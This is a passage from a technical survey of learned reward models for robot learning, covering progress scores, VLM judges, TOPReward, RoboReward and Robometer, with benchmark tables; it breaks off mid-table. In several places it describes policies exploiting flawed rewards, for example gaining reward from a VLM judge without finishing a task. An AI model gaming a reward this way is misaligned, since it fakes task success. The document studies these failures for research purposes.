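Researchers often test a progress model by checking whether its scores rise over a successful video. The usual measure is *value-order correlation* (VOC), which comes from GVL, a method that prompts a general vision-language model. It is the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the order of the frames. If $d_t$ is the difference between a frame's place in time and the place of its score among all $n$ scores, and there are no ties, then

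$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five frames have predicted scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The scores rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, so the second and third frames are each one place out. The squared rank differences sum to 2, and VOC is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. VOC ranges from −1 for perfectly reversed order to 1 for perfect order. It depends only on the order, so scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 also get a VOC of 1, although a robot could learn little from differences that small.

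A high VOC on successful videos does not show how the model scores failures. A model that only counted frames would get a perfect 1 on every successful video. It would give the same rising scores to an equally long video of an arm waving in front of a shut drawer. Successful videos cannot reveal this fault because time and progress increase together in them.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues measured both abilities on 17 simulated tasks that were new to the models. For the first, they correlated scores with time in successful demonstrations, which amounts to VOC. For the second, they took failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at each task and checked whether the average scores ranked the three kinds correctly. A perfect result is 1 in both columns of the table. LIV is a robotics reward model that they fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and Video-Language Critic learns to score later frames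 above earlier ones.

| Reward model | Order of frames in successful videos | Order of failed, near-successful and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, fine-tuned | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GVL | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ReWiND without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| ReWiND without demonstrations from the test setting | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| ReWiND with every frame's position marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |

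Video-Language Critic ordered frames better than any other rival to ReWiND, yet it tended to rank failures above successes. The variants of ReWiND provide stronger evidence because each differs from the full model in only one respect. Without demonstrations from the test setting, the model ordered the frames of successful videos almost as well as before but lost most of its ability to recognise failures. Marking every frame's position improved the ordering but made the model worse at recognising failures, as expected if it had begun to count frames. Choosing a reward model by VOC alone would have meant picking this version.

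### When time and progress come apart

The time label is accurate only if the demonstrator makes steady progress. Suppose a second operator opens the same drawer but hesitates for five frames after reaching the handle, so that the video has 15 frames instead of ten. Frames 4 to 9 look alike, but their labels rise from 0.27 to 0.60. In the first video, the same view was labeled 0.40. A network that receives one image at a time will learn something like the average of these labels, which does little harm. A network that receives the whole video so far may learn that waiting at the handle counts as progress, and a policy could then earn reward by waiting.

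Detours cause a worse error. If the operator reaches for the upper drawer, notices the mistake and moves down to the middle one, the labels rise throughout the detour. The model learns to rate a hand on the wrong handle as further along than a hand in mid-air. If the gripper loses its hold, the frame just after the slip gets a higher label than the frame just before it.

Repeated actions are also a problem. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that when a robot has to put several objects in a box, picking up the first and picking up the second can look nearly identical but belong at different points in the task. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that progress may not be steady in every task and suggest a model that can recognise cycles.

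A robot's own attempts contain many more such mistakes than expert demonstrations do. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings, or 15.7 hours, of a robot doing two warehouse jobs. In one, it turns parcels label-side up and pushes them on. In the other, it picks up a medicine bottle with a suction gripper, shows the bottle's code to a camera and puts it in a basket. Annotators marked where each stage began and ended and which frames showed errors, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. An operator steered the robot throughout 959 of the bottle recordings, and 66 of these (about 7%) contained a mistake. In another 244, a policy controlled the robot and an operator stepped in when needed, and 179 of these (73%) contained a mistake.

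Wang and colleagues replaced the time label with one that can fall. Each stage covers a fixed share of the total progress, which removes the effect of a slow stage on the others, and progress rises at a constant rate within it. During an error lasting $L$ frames, the label drops on every frame by

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which it had been rising and $v$ is its value when the error began. After the error it rises again, fast enough to reach the end of the stage on time. Suppose a stage runs from 0.2 to 0.6 over 40 frames, so that $\alpha = 0.01$, and the robot fumbles from the 20th frame to the 30th. The label climbs to 0.4, falls to 0.3 and then rises by 0.03 per frame to 0.6. This is still an approximation. A dropped bottle can undo a whole grasp in an instant, whereas the label never falls faster than it rose.

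They also built REMORA, a model that predicts these labels while the robot works. It carries a small visual memory from frame to frame, because a bottle in the gripper can look the same before and after scanning. It outputs probabilities for 201 levels of progress instead of a single number. If the image fits both 0.3 and 0.7, an average would give 0.5, which matches neither stage. REMORA instead finds the peaks in the distribution and takes the one closest to its previous estimate, so its output doesn't jump between stages but can still fall after a mistake.

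Wang and colleagues compared REMORA with SARM, an earlier progress model that also uses stage annotations, after training both on the new labels. They also tested REMORA using the median of its predicted distribution instead of the nearest peak. The error is the average gap between predicted and labelled progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The rank correlation compares the predictions with the order of the labels, not the order of the frames.

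| Task and measure | REMORA | REMORA, median | SARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels: error | 0.0110 | 0.0109 | 0.0177 |
| Parcels: rank correlation | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles: error | 0.0331 | 0.0604 | 0.0347 |
| Bottles: rank correlation | 0.959 | 0.870 | 0.978 |

Only one of the 196 parcel test recordings contained any mistakes, so the parcel test is a poor measure of how well REMORA handles them. It does show that a longer memory helps. REMORA's error was 0.0149 when its four input images came from the last tenth of a second, and 0.0114 when they spanned three seconds. The bottle test is harder, with mistakes in 25 of 120 recordings. Choosing the nearest peak cut the error by 45%, but REMORA's lead over SARM was small, and SARM was better at putting the moments of an attempt in order. REMORA's clearest advantage was in smoothness, where its error was more than 65% lower than SARM's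 on both tasks.

Wang and colleagues avoided VOC because it penalises a model for correctly identifying a setback. Suppose the true progress over five frames is 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, falling in the third because a bottle is dropped. A model that predicts exactly these values gets a VOC of 0.7, while one that just counts frames gets 1.

Handling mistakes this way loses much of the advantage of using time as a label, because people must mark stages and errors for each task. The dataset covers only two tasks on one type of robot, and every recording ends in success, so neither model has been used to score a failed attempt. Robometer, a more general reward model, keeps the time target for part of its training and adds comparisons between attempts to learn from failures. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on REMORA's scores, so it is not yet known whether tracking setbacks this closely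 produces a better reward.

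## The view that a general vision-language model can judge any task from a sentence

Success classifiers need photographs of each task, and progress models need videos of tasks done well. A vision-language model (VLM) has already trained on a vast number of images and texts from the web, including pictures of kneeling people and folded towels. Supporters of this view argue that a VLM can therefore reward a robot for kneeling or folding a towel without any robot data, so the user only has to describe the task in a sentence.

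If this works, it removes most of the preparation other signals need. An engineer could change the task by changing the sentence, and a household robot could practise a request that nobody had recorded. The reward should also improve whenever someone releases a better VLM. Researchers call this use *zero-shot*, meaning that the model gets no examples or extra training for the task. They have tried several ways of getting a numerical reward from the model.

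### Comparing an image with a sentence

The earliest of these methods relies on CLIP, a model made of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the two embeddings similar when the caption fits the image and dissimilar when it does not. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as the reward for a simulated humanoid robot. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the embedding of the current image and $\mathbf{g}$ that of a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

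$$R = \frac{\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{g}}{\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert}.$$

An image embedding also reflects things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the lighting or the floor. *Goal-baseline regularisation* is an optional step that reduces their influence. The user writes a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot", and CLIP turns it into an embedding $\mathbf{b}$. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the program draws a line $L$ through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$, moves $\mathbf{s}$ part of the way towards the nearest point on that line, and measures how far the result is from the goal:

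$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha \, \text{proj}_L \mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g} \right\rVert^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the reward is the plain cosine, and with $\alpha = 1$ it depends only on the position along the line. Suppose embeddings had three numbers, with $\mathbf{b} = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$ and $\mathbf{g} = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Two images show the robot equally close to kneeling but in different light, and their embeddings are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$. The plain cosine gives them rewards of 0.80 and 0.64. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the rewards are 0.815 and 0.775, so the gap due to lighting shrinks from 0.16 to 0.04. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would close the gap but might discard something relevant. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

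Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight humanoid tasks without the regularisation. For each task, they took the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, and a person judged 100 of its attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, but never stood on one leg or crossed its arms. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. The human judgements measure true success, though the researchers concede that their simple procedure might be biased.

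The results depended heavily on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the kneeling policy succeeded in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The size of the CLIP model also mattered. Three smaller models produced policies that never knelt, while the largest public one produced a policy that always did. Agreement between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with size, so a reward model can improve steadily for a while without visibly changing the robot's behaviour.

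*MVR* (2026), which uses this method as a baseline, describes the humanoid tasks as static. One picture is enough to recognise a kneeling robot, but many tasks involve motion. RoboCLIP, a related method, compares whole videos instead. When Gumbsch and colleagues tried it, its raw scores for successful videos of the same task differed by up to a factor of 1,000, and they had to rescale the scores for each task.

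### Asking for a verdict or a preference

Newer VLMs answer in text, so researchers can show one a video and ask whether the robot succeeded. Du and colleagues did this in 2023 with a VLM called Flamingo, but they first fine-tuned it for the task. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that Du and colleagues trained no policies on Flamingo's answers, so it remained unclear how well those answers would work for training.

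Gumbsch and colleagues tested a zero-shot version with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM with about eight billion adjustable numbers. The model received five frames and the instruction, and output 1 for success or 0 for failure. In a simulated task of putting a nut on a peg, they ran the model at every step, and it often output 1 while the robot was still picking up the nut. Across five training runs, the policies collected more and more reward but never completed the task. Schroeder and colleagues report that policies also exploit much larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, when these are used as judges.

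In two other simulated tasks, policies did worse when the VLM also had to explain its verdict, when it received the full video or only the last frame, and when it received a demonstration for comparison. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model was no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and sometimes worse. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make the judgement harder for the model.

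A VLM can also compare two images without having to judge either in isolation. In RL-VLM-F (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues give the VLM pairs of images from the robot's practice and ask which is closer to the goal. A smaller network $r$ then learns a score that fits these choices. The usual rule for such training sets the probability that image $A$ beats image $B$ to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

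If the network scores $A$ at 2 and $B$ at 1, it predicts that the VLM will prefer $A$ 73% of the time. If the VLM prefers $B$, training moves the two scores closer together. The VLM never has to give a number, and the finished network can score images without further calls to it. But the network serves only one task, as Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *ROBOMETER*, so each new sentence requires new comparisons and new training. The network also learns the VLM's consistent mistakes. If the VLM treats an open upper drawer as equal to an open middle drawer, the network will too.

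### Why GVL shuffles the frames

GVL (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM to score task progress in each frame of a video. The model receives the first frame, marked as 0% complete, and then the remaining frames in random order. It gives each of these a completion percentage, and the program puts the percentages in the video's original order.

Shuffling the frames stops the VLM from estimating progress by counting them. With ten frames in order, it could write 10%, 20%, 30% and so on without using the images. If it receives the seventh frame, then the second, then the tenth, it has to estimate progress from how far open the drawer is. But shuffling also removes information about motion, such as whether the arm is pulling or pushing a half-open drawer.

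GVL works much better with some models than with others. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) tested it on successful recordings from 33 of the datasets in Open X, using value-order correlation (VOC). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from Google, scored 0.57. The open models Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B scored 0.22 and about zero, respectively. When Gumbsch and colleagues based a reward on GVL, they had some success on simulated tasks, but far less than with true success marks. Training also took five hours instead of one and a half.

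### The probability of "True" as a progress score

Chen and colleagues think the open models fail because of the form of the answer. To do well at GVL, a model must follow a long instruction, keep to a format and write accurate percentages. Language models are unreliable at producing exact numbers, and a model may do these things badly even if it recognises what happens in the video.

Their method, TOPReward, therefore never asks for a number. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, by first calculating a probability for every token that could come next. The prompt contains the video up to the present moment and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, followed by a request to decide whether the statement is true. The program then reads off the probability of "True" as the next token, without generating any text. For the video up to frame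 $t$ and an instruction $x$, the reward is

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video}_{1:t},\, x).$$

Suppose the probability at four points in a drawer video is 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The rewards are then −6.9, −4.6, −2.3 and −0.7. To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale each video's rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives 0, 0.37, 0.74 and 1 here. This rescaling requires the complete video and can make a failed attempt look successful. An attempt in which the probability rose only from 0.001 to 0.002 would also end at 1, so comparisons between attempts have to use the original rewards.

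They also tried using the probability of the instruction's own words, but this worked less well. They suspect that if the task is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple is in view, peeled or not.

For testing, they built ManiRewardBench, which has 653 recordings of 130 real tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring tea and pushing puzzle pieces together to spell "GO". It covers four types of robot, and people marked where each stage of a task starts and ends. The progress test used 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks. The table gives VOC for this test and for the Open X recordings. It includes Robometer, the reward model that Liang and colleagues trained on about a million recordings.

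| Method and model | Open X | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| GVL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.57 to 0.75, depending on the robot |
| TOPReward, Molmo2-8B | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| TOPReward, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.45 to 0.58, depending on the robot |
| Robometer | 0.84 | 0.86 |

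The same Qwen model does about three to four times as well when the program reads a probability as when the model has to write percentages, which is good evidence that the answer format limited its performance. The larger Qwen model is slightly better on one collection and worse on the other, so it does not consistently show the benefit of size that Rocamonde and colleagues saw with CLIP. None of these tests covers the most capable VLMs of late 2026.

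TOPReward receives frames in order, so a high VOC might come from the length of the video alone. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks. The average reward at the end of the video fell from −1.68 to −5.04, a drop in probability from about 19% to 0.6%. The model therefore uses the instruction, but this test, like ReWiND's training on unrelated videos, doesn't isolate near misses such as the wrong drawer.

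They also tested whether the method could separate 150 successful attempts from 129 failures. A success scored higher than a failure in 94% of random pairs with the 8-billion-parameter model and in 97% with the 32-billion-parameter one, against 93% for Robometer. For this test, they combined the rise in the reward over the video with a separate yes-or-no question, and standardised both across all 279 attempts. A robot that has just finished a single attempt has no group of attempts to standardise against.

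In the tests on a real arm, TOPReward served to weight demonstrations. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and trained a policy to imitate them, giving each moment a weight of

$$\min\left(e^{0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})},\; 2\right).$$

A moment when the probability of "True" rises tenfold counts about 1.6 times as much as one when it stays level. Over ten trials per task, with partial credit for completed stages, the average score rose from 4.8 out of 10 with plain imitation to 6.8, and scores rose on every task. The largest gains, three points each, were for putting a doll in a box, picking up a cube and putting a cube in a cup. As in the real-robot tests of PROGRESSOR, the policy learned only from fixed recordings.

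### Two tests of TOPReward that disagree

Liang and colleagues tested TOPReward against Robometer on scenes that no model in the comparison had trained on, and TOPReward had a VOC of 0.40. In each of the two tests, the best method came from the team that ran the test.

| | Test by Chen and colleagues | Test by Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
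| Prompt, as described | A statement to confirm, without chat formatting | A question about whether the attempt completes the task |
| Recordings | ManiRewardBench, four types of robot | New scenes from three institutions, several types of robot |
| Correlation with time | By rank | Linear |
| TOPReward's VOC | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Robometer's VOC | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The model is the same, so it can't explain the gap. The difference in measures probably explains little of it. A linear correlation is lower than a rank correlation if the score stays flat for most of the video and jumps at the end, but Chen and colleagues also report a linear correlation of 0.92 with labelled progress.

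Unfamiliar scenes are a poor explanation too. Liang and colleagues ran a second test on recordings similar to Robometer's training data, and TOPReward scored 0.42. More than half of those recordings came from Open X, on which Chen and colleagues got 0.87. This comparison is loose because the two selections differ and the one Liang and colleagues used includes simulated robots. Still, TOPReward did about equally badly on both of Liang and colleagues' collections, which suggests that something in the procedure matters more than the scenes.

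The prompt's format could plausibly explain the gap between the two tests. Commercial chat models use a *chat template*, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's message from the reply. When Chen and colleagues put their own prompt into such a template, the average VOC of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.945 to 0.500 on three parts of ManiRewardBench, and from 0.947 to 0.269 on the two-armed robot. They think this may partly explain TOPReward's weak results with Gemini, whose interface requires the template. A change in formatting can therefore lower the score by almost as much as the gap between the two tests, but this does not prove that formatting caused the gap. Running both teams' code on the same recordings would show whether it did.

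The teams also report different results on failures. Liang and colleagues measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well each method's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. TOPReward got 0.13 and Robometer 0.64. TOPReward's 94% in the test by Chen and colleagues looks much better, but that test had no partly successful category and used the combined score.

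### How much depends on the wording

One objection to this view is that a sentence that is clear to a person may not get the right judgement from a VLM, and nobody can tell in advance which wording will. Even the token "True" was chosen by comparing how well various tokens separated successes from failures. Rocamonde and colleagues add that a short description may leave out part of what the user wants, a risk that grows as tasks become more complex. They advise checking the trained robot by independent means.

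Gumbsch and colleagues accept the objection and use a program to search for the wording. Their method, described earlier, builds a check for a single task by rewriting the instruction until the VLM's verdicts fit a few labelled demonstrations. The table shows its results on four simulated tasks, with three demonstrations each.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
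|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

For the can, the original instruction described the scene and said that the robot must place the can in the right container, but the VLM tended to accept clips in which the robot had only picked it up. The new instruction requires the can to be sitting stably in a compartment, with the gripper no longer touching it and the arm at rest. In the stick task, the original wording led the VLM to reject everything. These percentages come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the wording works on new attempts.

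Training policies on the rewards is a better test of the rewording. Gumbsch and colleagues did this on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, giving one reward at the end of each attempt. Rewording the instructions raised the success rate by up to 40% and beat every other VLM-based reward they compared, including RoboReward, a VLM fine-tuned on robot data. When the task was to push a mug under a coffee machine, the policies did almost as well as those trained with true success labels. Policies also improved on the square nut task, even though the new wording makes the VLM miss most successful clips there, which suggests that missing many successes does less harm than rewarding a few failures.

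In a test where a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, the search used ten demonstrations. After about 100 practice attempts, the success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written check on the gripper's position. The test covered only one task with three training runs, and the arm started with the lid already in its grip.

Some of the instructions the search found are odd. One describes a blue stick as red. Another requires a green dot near the coffee machine's spout, which is probably a marker that the simulator draws at the goal. Two of the three wordings for closing a box require the robot to lift the box off the table, although the task is only to put the lid on. All three box wordings led to policies of similar quality. The wording works because it matches how this VLM responds to these images, so a person can't easily check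 it by reading, and it may not suit another model or another room. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction may fit the demonstrations too closely to work well if conditions change before practice begins. The method also needs a few labelled demonstrations for every task, so it loses much of the appeal of specifying a task with a sentence alone.

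## The view that a reward model must be trained on failures

Rewording an instruction can correct some of a general model's mistakes, but only for one task at a time. Other researchers prefer to correct the model itself by training it further on recordings of robots. They think the choice of recordings matters most, because a model can't learn to reject failures from recordings that don't include any.

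Public robot datasets contain few failures because teams collect recordings mainly for imitation learning, which needs good examples, and filter out failed attempts. Collecting failures on purpose takes time on real hardware and may damage it. If a reward model trains only on successful drawer openings, it can fit the data perfectly by giving the maximum reward to any smooth pull, including one on the wrong drawer.

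Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) make the argument most fully in *Position*. They tested three reward models: ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM that its developers fine-tuned to estimate progress. The test used RoboArena, a collection of real attempts from many sites, where people run robot policies on tasks they choose and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a pair of attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluator. Guessing would give 0.5.

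The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking up and placing objects. Their accuracy fell to the low or middle 0.60s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 on using tools. In one recording, a robot pouring nuts onto a plate spills some over the edge, while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. In another, a robot that has to lift a lid without hitting a bowl hits the bowl, and all three models still give it high rewards.

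Part of the disagreement may come from how Tian and colleagues scored attempts. They added up the model's rewards for every frame, so a long attempt that stayed around half progress could score higher than a short, successful one. But this can't explain why the rewards kept rising while the nuts fell.

### Making failures out of successful videos

Lee and colleagues built RoboReward mostly from demonstrations, the kind of data that proponents of this view criticize. Most of the data comes from Open X, which holds about a million demonstrations. Many of the datasets in Open X repeatedly show the same scene, so the team took at most 1,200 recordings from each dataset.

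To decide what the model should output, they first trained reward models in three simulated tasks to give either a success mark, a continuous progress score or a progress score from 1 to 5. Policies trained with either kind of progress score learned nearly as well as those trained with the simulator's true reward, but policies trained with the learned success mark did much worse. They chose the five-point scale and defined it by the final state of the scene. The examples in the last column are invented and describe a robot told to put a mug on a plate with the handle to the left.

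| Score | Final state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change that matters to the task | The mug has not moved |
| 2 | A small, insufficient change | The mug is slightly nearer the plate |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet | The mug is beside the plate |
| 4 | Right place and intent, with one minor requirement unmet | The mug is on the plate, handle to the right |
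| 5 | Every requirement met | The mug is on the plate, handle to the left |

The score depends only on the final state, so a robot that knocks the mug over, rights it and then puts it on the plate can still earn a 5. The scale therefore does not measure the collisions that concern Tian and colleagues.

A demonstration gets a 5 for its own instruction. Lee and colleagues get lower scores from the same video by changing the instruction, which they call *counterfactual relabelling*. Suppose a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction had been to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video would get partial credit, because the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction had been to clean the pot, it would get a 1.

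Language models write these instructions. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second of the video and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state. It then plans a different way of falling short for each score from 1 to 4, with higher scores closer to success. A small text model, Qwen3, turns each plan into a command of under 25 words. GPT-5 mini checks the finished set, and the program starts again if the scores are inconsistent. This process is too slow to run while a robot practises, so Lee and colleagues use it once, to create training data for a faster model.

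They also cut videos short. A drawer video that stops when the gripper reaches the handle keeps its instruction but gets a low score, and one that stops with the drawer halfway out gets a higher score. The program makes a few such clips from each video and checks their scores in the same way.

With relabelling, the correct score for one video can be anything from 1 to 5 depending on the instruction, so a model can't predict the score without using the instruction. Clipping similarly makes the model use the end of the video, since two clips can start identically and have different correct scores. But neither method produces examples of mistakes, such as dropping a mug or missing a handle, because the robot in these videos is always carrying out some task competently. The real failures come from RoboArena, which contributes 7,337 of the 45,072 training examples, though some of the RoboArena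 examples are successes.

### What the made-up failures contribute

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the four- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on this data. For testing, they set aside 2,831 examples whose original task descriptions do not appear in the training set. A person checked each example against its video, and the team discarded any whose score was not justified.

The benchmark measures the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the true score $r_i$:

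$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|.$$

If a model predicts 4, 2 and 5 where the true scores are 5, 2 and 3, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and the MAE is their average, 1. A lower MAE is better. The table gives the MAE for the whole benchmark and for the RoboArena part, where people scored real attempts by robot policies.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
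| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboReward 8B ranked first among 22 models, ahead of much larger ones and of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics. The general models in the table date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold against the best ones of late 2026. The ranking also varies between robots. On recordings of a robot making coffee and toast, RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.890, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

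RoboReward's lead is less secure than it looks in the first column. The overall figure averages 23 datasets equally, so RoboArena counts for only one twenty-third of it despite supplying 1,000 of the 2,831 examples. Most of the rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations and failures made by relabelling and clipping, the same methods that produced the training data. Fine-tuning cut the 8B model's error by 25% on the whole benchmark but by only 9% on RoboArena. GPT-5 mini's second place also calls for some caution, because it planned and checked the made-up labels, although people verified them afterwards. On RoboArena, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B before fine-tuning.

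The same difference appears when Lee and colleagues retrain the 4B model without some of the data:

| Training data for the 4B model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any made-up failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Fine-tuning without made-up failures made the model worse, raising its error on the whole benchmark from 1.032 to 1.450. This is probably because every Open X video in this version of the data was a success with a score of 5, so the model could learn to give a 5 to anything that looked like Open X. The result is good evidence that a reward model can't train on successes alone.

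The evidence that made-up failures can replace real ones is weaker. On RoboArena, they make no real difference, and all of the improvement comes from the 7,337 human-scored attempts. Lee and colleagues reply that RoboArena covers only one type of robot and that the made-up failures are needed for variety. That is plausible, but their benchmark contains no real failures from other types of robot, so it can't show whether a model trained on relabelled videos recognises when an unfamiliar robot arm drops a mug.

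### RoboReward on a real arm

Lee and colleagues then used the 8B model to train policies on a WidowX, a small robot arm. The arm started with a policy that had learned many tasks by imitation. It then practised two new tasks for 6,000 steps each, in attempts of up to 70 steps. Lee and colleagues compared three sources for the reward given at the end of each attempt: a person who marked success or failure, RoboReward 8B, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

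| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human success mark | 75% | 90% |

The policy trained with RoboReward moved the monkey in 10 of 20 trials, compared with 2 with Gemini's reward and 15 with human marks. Twenty trials are enough to show a convincing advantage over Gemini on this task, but the true gap between RoboReward and human marks could easily be larger or smaller than the measured one. On the drawer task, the results with RoboReward and human marks differed by only two trials. RoboReward had not trained on either task or setting, but it had trained on 3,826 examples from the same type of arm. It also ranked above Gemini on the benchmark, and in simulation Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models tended to train better policies.

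### Learning from comparisons between attempts

Real failures are hard to use for training because nobody knows the right progress score for each moment. If a gripper lifts a cup, drops it, chases it across the table and gives up, an annotator could draw many different progress curves. It is much easier to say that this attempt was worse than a demonstration of the same task. Liang and colleagues based Robometer on this observation.

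They collected over a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. The collection includes demonstrations, videos of kitchen work, simulations, and failed attempts that other teams had recorded while robots practised or while studying failure. Robometer itself is a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with small networks attached that read off three outputs. Training adds up one loss for each:

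$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}.$$

The progress loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$ trains the model to predict the time label $t/T$ on demonstrations. The model assigns a probability to each of ten progress levels, and the reward is the average of these levels weighted by probability. The success loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$ trains a separate output to be 1 on the last frame of a demonstration and 0 on all earlier frames, with extra weight on the rarer kind of frame.

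For the preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$, the model receives two videos and one instruction and outputs a number $z$, which takes the place of the score difference in RL-VLM-F's formula. If $\sigma(z)$ is the resulting probability that the first video is better, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(z) & \text{if the first video is better} \\ -\log (1-\sigma(z)) & \text{if the second is better.} \end{cases}$$

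With $z = 2$, the model assigns an 88% probability to the first video being ahead. The loss is 0.13 if the first video is ahead and 2.13 if it isn't. Each video in a pair contributes exactly eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

The program forms these pairs without annotators, in three ways:

- It pairs attempts at the same task that had different outcomes, such as a demonstration and a failure, or two attempts with different RoboArena scores.
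- It pairs videos of different tasks and keeps only one of the two instructions. The video that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress target of zero throughout.
- It pairs part of a demonstration with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards, as in ReWiND. The forward version wins, and the progress target falls while the other one rewinds.

A failed recording therefore needs no progress labels at all. It only has to carry an instruction and the information that it failed.

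Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 recordings from the new scenes that they also used to test TOPReward. Their score for ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts is Kendall's $\tau_a$. For $C$ pairs of attempts in the right order and $D$ in the wrong order, out of $n$ pairs,

$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n}.$$

If there are no ties, a score of 0 means half the pairs are in the right order, and 0.5 means three quarters are. The table compares three versions of Robometer on this score, on VOC and on the average gap between the final rewards of successes and failures.

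| Training | VOC | Ranking score | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
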